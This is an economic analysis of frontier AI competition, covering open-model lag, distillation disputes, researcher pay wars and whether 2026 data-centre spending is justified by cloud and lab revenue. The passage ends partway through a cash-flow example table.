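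Open (or open-weight) models give a broader measure. To estimate their lag behind closed models, Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Its *Open-weight models* also reports the lag in cybersecurity skills. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on tests, some of them unpublished.

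| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Best open model, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

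The estimated lag between open and closed models depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if an open model's estimated score has to be higher than that of the closed model it is catching up with. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on CAISI's. Some developers may tune their models to well-known tests. Leading labs also keep some of their best models private, so the real lag is probably longer than the one measured from public scores.

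Even a lag of eight months is short for technology that costs billions of dollars to develop. But if followers could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they would run few experiments and spend most of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, while Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more than three-quarters of their research compute on things other than final runs, so they have a lot of work to do themselves, whatever they learn from the leaders.

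Some of that work may repeat experiments that OpenAI has already run. But MiniMax and Z.ai together spent only about $300 million on research compute other than final runs, roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's equivalent spending in 2024. Large-scale duplication would have to be among the biggest labs, and OpenAI is the only one of those with a published estimate of how its research compute spending divides between final runs and other work.

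### Training on rivals' outputs

A lab can also catch up by collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

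In September, Caixin Global (2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of the same practice and called it the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims groundless and said distillation was common practice, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

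Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. Epoch AI is more cautious and guesses that distillation can cut the computing a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so distillation explains only part of that result.

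The data itself is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude. At an assumed average price of $20 per million tokens, that would cost $2 million, or about 1.4 percent of MiniMax's research compute spending. But much smaller models lose a lot of the original model's ability, and a lab still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error to develop broad reasoning skills.

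*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred researchers from training on rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, he expected copying to save time, although his judgement alone is weak evidence of how much it saves.

Spillovers also run from China to America. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. They have permission to do so, which wastes fewer resources than covert copying. A lab that copies covertly pays for networks of disguised accounts, and its rival pays for systems to detect them, neither of which improves a model.

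### What fast copying does to the leader's reward

Fast copying saves followers from repeating a discovery, but it also reduces the reward for making one. Suppose a discovery costs $1 billion in experiments and earns the leader an extra $200 million a month in profit until others match it. With an eight-month lead, the leader earns $1.6 billion, more than the experiments cost. With a four-month lead, it earns only $800 million, so it would rather wait for someone else to make the discovery.

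Suppose also that copying costs $100 million, and that three followers would otherwise each have spent $1 billion on the same experiments. Copying then saves $2.7 billion, provided someone still makes the discovery. If nobody does and the discovery would have been worth $5 billion to society, copying has done more harm than good. This problem arises in Doraszelski's model, where firms invest too little when the loser can copy the winner at once.

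There is little sign so far that copying has discouraged the leading companies from spending on research. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while open models were only about three months behind. Short leads may even have encouraged the spending. Epoch AI argues that a company with a small lead cannot rely on one model for long and faces pressure to keep developing better ones.

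A lab in that position pays for discoveries more often and profits from each for less time. Whether this spending is excessive depends on how much customers gain from each new model. Telling whether copying has reduced research would require knowing how much the leading labs would have spent if their leads had lasted longer.

### Secrecy and repeated experiments

Secrecy is the most likely cause of wasteful duplication, particularly of failed experiments. If four labs each secretly spend $50 million to learn that an approach does not work, they spend $200 million in total. If the first lab had published its failure, the others could have saved up to $150 million. But the first lab gains nothing by warning its rivals, and may gain if they waste their time. Some of this knowledge still spreads when staff change employers.

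Even labs that give their models away keep much of their knowledge secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Another lab can use such a model without knowing how its developers chose the data or which options they rejected.

Secrecy has a benefit too, because it lengthens the leader's advantage and so strengthens the incentive to do research. But followers catch up quickly anyway, so this benefit may not justify the secrecy. Rivals can learn what is possible from a released model and train on its answers, while the failed experiments behind it stay hidden. However, the lag might be even shorter if the labs were more open.

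An independent auditor could measure duplication directly by comparing two labs' experiment records and counting the experiments that one lab ran after the other already had the answer, excluding repeats meant to check a doubtful result. Denain and Wu expected that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic might reveal how much those companies spend on experiments. Those figures would help estimate the size of the problem, but they wouldn't show how much work is duplicated, because two labs can spend the same amount on entirely different experiments.

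### What customers gain from several suppliers

A lab that discovers nothing new can still be useful if it makes AI cheaper. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot priced its Kimi K3 model well below the American models it was challenging. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one text ranking while costing 40 percent less. CAISI found more mixed results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

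A lower price transfers money from the seller to existing customers, but society gains when it also attracts new ones. Suppose a yearly subscription costs $100, of which $30 pays for running the model. A second lab spends $400 million a year to offer a near copy, and the price falls to $60. Ten million more people subscribe, and the service is worth $80 a year to them on average. After running costs, that adds $50 of value per new subscriber, or $500 million a year in total. This exceeds the second lab's $400 million in spending, so the lab is worth having even though its research produced no new knowledge.

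If a third lab then spends another $400 million, the price falls to $50, and demand responds at the same rate, 2.5 million more people subscribe. The service is worth about $55 to each of them, so they add about $63 million, and the third lab's spending is mostly waste. The first competitor usually lowers prices the most, and later ones have to offer something different to justify their cost.

Open-weight models can provide price competition with less duplication, because after one developer has trained a model, many companies can compete on the price of running it without paying for another training run. But the developer earns less, which again weakens the incentive to train the next model.

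The value of variety is harder to measure, but some variety is clearly valuable. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. This work has little in common with building another general-purpose chatbot, even if some of the methods are the same.

Trade restrictions also affect what counts as waste. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for national security reasons. A Chinese lab that rebuilds Claude's abilities may repeat a lot of research, but it also serves customers who cannot buy Claude. The money spent on that repetition is part of the cost of the restriction and has to be weighed against any security benefit.

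## Testing what the bidding for researchers costs society

When a researcher changes labs, she takes some of her old employer's secrets with her, which can save the new one from repeating failed experiments. Labs pay heavily for such moves. Most of that money is a transfer from shareholders to researchers, so society's losses are instead the delays to projects, the time spent on recruiting, and the work those researchers would otherwise have done.

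### Offers and confirmed payments

The best-known figures date from the summer of 2025, when Meta set up a lab to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at every task. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a WIRED report of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years. According to Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer denied it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* reported that Mark Zuckerberg said "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but acknowledged paying a premium for the best people. Both sides had reasons to distort the figures, since Altman wanted Meta's recruits to look mercenary and Meta would not want the next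 recruit to expect as much.

Most offers were smaller. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* cites a New York Times report that Meta typically offered elite researchers tens of millions of dollars, and says most of the money came as stock over several years.

The largest reported offer, from Meta to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, was worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) explains that this total assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong share price. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, and nobody is known to have received $1.5 billion.

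| Payment or offer | Amount | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Google's deal with Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Signed deal, but the price includes a technology licence |
| Meta's investment in Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | Completed deal, but Meta also got 49 percent of the company |
| Google's deal with Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | Signed deal, but the price includes a technology licence |
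| Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple | $200 million | Press report; Pang joined Meta |
| Meta's top packages | Up to $300 million over four years | Press report |
| Meta's signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | Altman's statement, which Meta denied |
| Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Press report; Tulloch refused |

The prices of the company deals are the most reliable figures, but they are not pay. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer when Meta bought a stake in Scale, and Google hired the founders of Windsurf and Character.AI while licensing their technology. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each price was for the people.

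Senior researchers continued to move between AI companies in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week. In July, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* relays a report that she was rejoining OpenAI within days. These moves show that senior researchers are mobile, but they don't measure the cost of hiring them.

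### What staff cost

Company filings give firmer figures, but only averages. Anthropic's staff costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That average covers all 5,300 employees, including those who do no research. Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the total (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Staff costs were more than twice Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but only 15 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

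OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across roughly 4,000 employees. Fortune (2026) took the average from the Wall Street Journal, not from a public filing.

Much larger numbers appeared when Anthropic priced its shares for a stock market listing in November. At $83 a share, employees' options and stock units cover shares worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. This wealth built up over years, and the total does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options. The total is also poor evidence of bidding, because someone who accepted $500,000 of stock that later rose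 a hundredfold would now have $50 million, though no lab offered her that much.

### Why high pay is mostly a transfer

The supply of experienced researchers hardly changes in the short run, even if every lab doubles its offers, because a doctorate takes years and only a few well-funded labs let people run very large training jobs. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a headhunter who thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

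In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found the same problem with public research funding. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Using American survey data, he found that government R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how well research funding works may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high.

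*Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article discussing Goolsbee's paper, points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get these raises. That makes it less likely that wages rose for some reason common to all engineers.

If 10 percent higher pay attracts 2 percent more researchers, the wage bill rises by about 12 percent, but the amount of research rises by only 2 percent.

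Goolsbee also concluded that public funding crowds out private research, because firms that get no funding still have to pay the higher wages. AI labs' bidding probably has a similar effect on universities, small companies and government agencies. If these employers keep their researchers by paying more, the extra pay is still a transfer, but if they lose researchers, society loses the work those people would have done there.

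Goolsbee's estimates cover a broad range of scientists, so they don't give a number for AI. People who have trained frontier models are probably in even tighter supply than physicists were. But software engineers and physicists can retrain, so a rise in pay that lasts several years should bring in more people than a sudden one.

### When a move helps

In a hypothetical example, a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year at lab A and would be worth $10.5 million a year at lab B. Her departure would delay A's projects at a one-off cost of $1.5 million, and recruiting her would take up $0.3 million of other people's time. If she spends two years at B, society gains $1 million of extra output but loses $1.8 million to the delay and recruiting, leaving it $0.8 million worse off. She would have to stay more than 3.6 years for society to gain.

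That calculation excludes her pay, which depends on how much each lab would bid. Each lab would bid the value of her work, adjusted for the cost of the move, plus any profit it would lose if the other lab employed her. The table gives totals for the two years, assuming that the labs collect the full value of her work and that she takes the best offer.

| Millions of dollars over two years | Neither lab takes profit from the other | Each would lose $10 million to the other | A would lose $10 million, B $16 million |
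|---|---|---|---|
| Most that A would pay | 21.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Most that B would pay | 20.7 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| Outcome | She stays | She stays | She moves |
| Her pay, approximately | 20.7 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Effect on society | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

In all three cases, the researcher earns at least five times the $4 million she would have made without a second bidder. When both labs have the same amount to lose, rivalry raises her pay by about half but does not change where she works. She makes the wasteful move only when B has more to lose than A, perhaps because B has fallen behind and badly needs to catch up.

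### Pay in proportion

If the leading labs employed 1,000 researchers at an average of $10 million a year, their pay would total $10 billion, about 1.4 percent of the $730 billion that the four largest companies expect to spend on capex in 2026. If half of the researchers moved every year and each move caused the same $1.8 million of disruption, the resource cost would be $0.9 billion, or 0.12 percent of capex. Even ten times that amount would be well within the uncertainty in the capex totals.

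Pay looks much larger when compared with research budgets. OpenAI's $6 billion of stock pay in 2025 was about two-thirds of the $9 billion it was on course to spend on research compute, although much of the stock went to people who do no research. Measuring only computing therefore leaves out a large part of what a lab spends to compete. But much of that pay is a transfer, like a chipmaker's excess profit.

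### What churn uses up

Axios notes that research teams rely on trust and shared knowledge, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. Good timing can limit the damage. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta had launched its new models and its assistant, Muse, in September 2026. He then went to Anthropic to work on model performance, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

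Companies can also pay repeatedly for the same people. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought back Shazeer, a former employee, and about two years later he left for OpenAI.

Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to data cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). If each hire took up $300,000 worth of recruiters', interviewers' and new colleagues' time, the hiring cost about $230 million, and Meta still ended the year with seven fewer scientists. Some of the hires would have moved without a bidding war, so the bidding accounts for only part of this cost. Even the full $230 million is less than 0.2 percent of Meta's expected capital spending for 2026.

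Retention bonuses, like the millions of dollars that some OpenAI employees reportedly received in August 2025, are transfers from companies to employees, but the time executives spend recruiting is a real cost to society. Zuckerberg met potential recruits at his homes, and 智能涌现 reports that ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui to lead the company's AI work. Disputes over hiring also take up lawyers' time. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, alleging that it used internal codenames to extract secrets from job candidates.

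Departures from universities may harm society more than any of this. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in the past few years, according to a count in The Atlantic cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). Professors publish much of their research, which benefits others, and they train new researchers. If each of the 80 would have produced one doctoral graduate a year, there would be 80 fewer new specialists a year, which would also help keep pay high.

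The real loss is probably smaller, because colleagues can take over some of the students and some professors will return. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports, for example, that the economist Chad Jones joined Anthropic while on leave from Stanford.

Governments also lose potential staff to the bidding. Axios argues that few AI specialists will choose public service when they can expect tens of millions of dollars elsewhere. This could be harmful if it leaves agencies without the people they need to test powerful models.

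### What society gains when researchers move

The most ordinary benefit is a better match between researchers and employers. Researchers choose employers partly for computing, freedom to follow their preferred approach and influence over what gets built. Zuckerberg said that having the most computing per researcher helps Meta attract the best people. But when a new recruit gets thousands of chips to test an idea, someone else usually has to go without them. Society gains only if the recruit's idea is better than the one that would otherwise have used the chips.

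Knowledge that moves with a researcher can be worth much more. 智能涌现 describes companies competing for "recipes", accumulated know-how about model size, the mix of training data and which tricks work. In 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's pre-training of models that handle images as well as text. He quickly helped ByteDance make the advances behind its successful video model, Seedance.

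If a new hire can warn her lab that a $50 million experiment will fail, society saves many times the $1.8 million of disruption in the example, even if the lab hired her only to catch up with a rival. But as with other kinds of copying, the rival then has less reason to pay for the next discovery. Some of this knowledge also spreads without a hire, because candidates describe their teams' methods in job interviews.

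High pay should also encourage more people to train. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba pay doctoral interns in their most important research areas up to 5,000–6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years ago, according to 智能涌现. But some researchers expect AI to automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining power, so the pay premium could shrink before a student who starts now finishes a doctorate.

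Romer (2001) considers the government's side of this choice in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. When supply is as tight as it is in AI, subsidizing demand mostly raises pay. Funding training adds researchers, but only after a delay.

Employers, by contrast, have less reason to train people whom rivals will hire away. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the big Chinese technology companies increasingly serve as training grounds. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

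### Whether pay is evidence of a race

Large computing budgets can explain very high pay without a race. If a lab spends $9 billion a year on computing for research, someone who makes that computing 1 percent more productive adds the equivalent of $90 million a year. Meta's top reported package works out to $75 million a year, about 0.1 percent of its 2025 capital spending.

The economist Avi Goldfarb told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a person who could raise Meta's results by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta's profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion, so a 0.16 percent rise would have covered that pay. Goldfarb added that it was "not obvious" whether such people were overpaid or underpaid. He was comparing pay with the gain to the company, and some of that gain could come at rivals' expense.

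A large budget affects only how much a lab is willing to pay. A researcher needs a second bidder to get close to that amount, but the two labs need not be in a winner-take-all contest for customers. In the example, she earns $20.7 million even when neither lab takes any profit from the other.

Pay at Chinese labs, which also compete hard for staff, provides a rough check. ChinaTechNews puts pay for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan a year (about $2.8 million), and 智能涌现 reports packages above 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) for a handful of people. Both figures are far below $75 million. Smaller computing budgets could explain the gap, but so could differences in company valuations and general pay levels.

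The case that companies are racing rests mainly on how they choose whom to recruit. Ning argues that companies bid for a researcher according to what they would lose if a rival hired that person. Seven of the 11 Meta recruits that Wang listed in 2025 had worked at OpenAI, which fits that argument. But OpenAI was also one of the few places where people could learn to build leading models, so Meta might have hired them even if it did not care about weakening OpenAI.

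Racing probably adds to researchers' pay, but most of that pay can be explained without it. A sharper test would compare offers to a rival's current staff with offers to equally experienced people who recently left that rival. Former staff still know many of the rival's methods, but hiring them cannot disrupt its projects. If labs consistently paid much more for current staff, they would appear to be paying for the disruption. The comparison would have to account for the fact that former staff may be less able or have outdated knowledge.

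## Testing whether expected revenue justifies the spending

High pay, rush orders and parallel research can all occur without a race if the market is large enough. If market size does explain the spending, the equipment should earn enough over its working life to repay its cost and give investors a normal return.

If a company spends C on equipment that lasts n years, and investors require a yearly return r, the equipment has to earn this much each year:

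C·r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

Banks use the same formula to calculate payments on a fixed-rate loan. The table applies it to $730 billion, the midpoint of the four largest companies' capex guidance for 2026. The resulting amounts exclude the cost of running the equipment, which revenue must also cover.

| Useful life | Needed each year at a 10% return, $ billion | Needed each year at a 15% return, $ billion |
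|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 294 | 320 |
| 4 years | 230 | 256 |
| 5 years | 193 | 218 |
| 6 years | 168 | 193 |

The equipment's lifespan affects the revenue needed to justify the spending far more than the rate of return does. At a 10 percent return, shortening the lifespan from six years to three adds $126 billion a year to the revenue needed. Keeping the lifespan at six years and raising the return to 15 percent adds only $25 billion a year.

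Applying a single useful life to all the spending is a simplification. Alphabet told investors that 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure spending went to servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centres, which last seven to 40 years (Fitzgerald). If all four companies divided their spending this way and data centres lasted 20 years on average, the companies would need $139 billion a year with servers that last six years and $221 billion with servers that last three.

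Running costs raise the required revenue further. If electricity, staff and other running costs took 30 cents of every dollar of revenue, the $168 billion would rise to $240 billion and the $294 billion to $420 billion. The companies would need that revenue every year until the equipment wore out, plus additional revenue to cover the equipment they bought the next year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would require another $230 billion a year for six years, before running costs.

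Edward Conard (2026) summarises a longer-range estimate by William Gildea and Azeem Azhar. In their high-investment case, companies have $3.5 trillion of AI capital in service by 2030. Covering depreciation, operating costs and a 15 percent return would take about $1.3 trillion a year in infrastructure revenue, 7.4 times the current level. Revenue would have to grow about 65 percent a year for four years.

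### How long chips keep earning

Companies depreciate servers, which means they spread the cost over each server's assumed life, usually five to six years. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable* argues that this is too long for AI hardware. Nvidia brings out better chips every year, so old ones stop being profitable long before they break. The investment firm reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100 chip fell from nearly $8 at its 2024 peak to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026.

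Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023. A chip rented out 80 percent of the time would earn that back in about six months at $8 an hour, 17 months at $3 and more than four years at $1. Paying for electricity, staff and the rest of the data centre would lengthen these periods.

A chip can also run for six years and still be a bad investment, because its owner will keep using it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, even if it never recovers the purchase price. If rents fall by a third each year, in line with Epoch AI's average for the cost of computing, $730 billion of six-year equipment would have to earn $333 billion in its first year and only $44 billion in its last. The first-year figure is more than the equipment would have to earn each year if it lasted only three years and earned the same amount in each.

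The assumed life of the equipment also greatly affects reported profits. If 65 percent of the $730 billion goes to servers and networking, annual depreciation on them is $79 billion with an assumed life of six years and $158 billion with three. A longer assumed life delays when a bad investment shows up as a loss, but it does not change how much cash the equipment brings in.

Other evidence also suggests that computing has stayed valuable. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Anthropic probably would not pay that premium if it could get enough suitable computing on old chips for a dollar an hour. However, a shortage keeps old chips profitable only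 while it lasts, so the companies' assumption of six years remains untested for this generation of equipment.

A falling rent can also be a transfer from a chip's owner to customers. Suppose a chip does work worth $10,000 a year to customers, and competition cuts its annual rent from $8,000 to $3,000. The owner loses $5,000 and customers gain it, but the chip still does the same work. A chip can therefore have a shorter useful life for its owner than for society. The loss to owners is also a form of business stealing, because a company that installs new chips does not count the income its rivals lose on their old ones.

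### Cloud revenue and signed orders

The best evidence of demand comes from the three largest cloud businesses. The table gives their results for the third quarter of 2026. The AWS figures come from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), the Azure figures from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and the Google Cloud figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

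| | Revenue, $ billion | Growth in a year | Operating margin | Order backlog, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 39% | 578 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | – | 677 (all commercial contracts) |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 36% | 568 |

Together the three had sales of $110 billion, 56 percent more than a year earlier, which is an increase of about $157 billion at an annual rate. Another year of growth at the same pace would add about $245 billion. That is slightly more than the $240 billion needed to justify 2026's spending if equipment lasts six years, but well short of the $420 billion needed if it lasts three.

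The comparison is rough. Cloud customers do not have to pay for all of the $730 billion, because it includes spending on Meta's data centres, Amazon's warehouses and the computers that run Google's own products. But some of the new cloud revenue comes from ordinary storage and databases, or from equipment bought in earlier years.

Profits have risen even faster than sales. In a year, operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at AWS and from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud. Together, the two businesses kept about 49 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit after depreciation. This is strong evidence that customers value the new capacity at more than it costs to provide.

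Future margins may be lower, though. Companies start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use, so much of 2026's spending has not yet reduced profits. Google's growth also came partly from selling systems built on its own AI chips, and a hardware sale does not bring in revenue every quarter the way a cloud contract does.

The backlogs total $1.8 trillion, about two and a half times the four companies' capex for 2026. Microsoft's backlog includes software contracts that need little new computing. Some of the largest customers are frontier labs, which may not be able to pay if they grow more slowly than expected. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its current annualized revenue.

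Shortages are better evidence about the present. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the quarter because of late deliveries, and it still expects Azure's growth to rise to 49–50 percent next quarter. Amazon's Andy Jassy believes AWS will become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years (D'Innocenzio). From its current annual revenue rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow about 40 percent a year to get there in five years, or 18 percent a year in ten.

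Meta has no large cloud business, so its return on AI spending has to come mostly from better advertising and its own AI products. Its revenue rose by 26 percent in the third quarter, but its operating profit, excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge, rose by only about 11 percent. Better-targeted ads may also take business from other ad sellers, and that part of Meta's return would not be a gain to society.

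### Revenue and losses at the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are in very different financial positions.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | About 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Operating profit or loss | −10.9, before stock pay | −0.6 |
| Operating profit or loss in the previous quarter | −10.1, before stock pay | +1.0 |

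Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly everything it does, including research. Its operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock pay, its margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the company's first prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of the loss came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, which became more expensive for Anthropic on paper as its valuation rose. He puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

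OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent in one quarter. That is rapid progress, but the figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, and the loss in dollars still grew.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, adds that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Such a large discrepancy in current revenue figures is a reason to be more cautious about OpenAI's forecasts for 2030.

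*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵) gives the breakdown. OpenAI earned $13 billion in revenue and spent $7.5 billion directly on providing its services, which left $5.5 billion before other expenses. It then spent $19.2 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, so its loss came mainly from developing new models.

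The two labs' combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to $27 billion in a quarter, so their growth cannot come only from taking each other's customers. But they also push each other's prices down. Anthropic says price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut the price of its latest models to attract businesses. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years (鲍). That many close substitutes would probably shift some of AI's value from the labs to customers.

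### Counting each customer's money once

In 2025, OpenAI received $13 billion from its customers and paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft. Adding the two figures would suggest $30.2 billion of demand, but OpenAI's customers paid only $13 billion. At least $4.2 billion of what Microsoft received must have come from OpenAI's investors or other funds. To find out whether customers will pay for the data centres, a researcher should treat the lab and the cloud company as a single business and leave out payments between them.

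For the third quarter of 2026, the three clouds' $110 billion and the two labs' $27 billion total $137 billion. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were about half of its total costs in 2025. If both labs now pay half of their costs to these three clouds, the sum counts about $20 billion twice, and customers other than the labs are paying about $117 billion. The correction is smaller if the labs buy more of their computing elsewhere.

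Gildea and Azhar estimate that infrastructure companies would have to collect $1.3 trillion by 2030. The companies that sell AI services would need revenue of $1.9–2.6 trillion, from which they would pay the infrastructure companies. Adding the two figures would count those payments twice and greatly exaggerate how much customers would have to spend.

### Why free cash flow has fallen

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon had an outflow of $33.5 billion, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had an inflow of $18.6 billion.

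Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the previous twelve months to minus $42.4 billion in the latest twelve because its capital spending rose by more than the cash from its operations. Operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion to $168.3 billion, while net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Alphabet's third-quarter figure also includes a European fine of $5.2 billion and the cost of stocking up on chips to sell.

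Negative cash flow is weak evidence of a bad investment. For example, a hypothetical company buys equipment for $100 million, $200 million and $400 million in three successive years. Each purchase starts earning a year later and lasts six years.

| Millions of dollars | Each $100 earns $30 a year | Each $100 earns $15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, year 1 | −100 | −100 |
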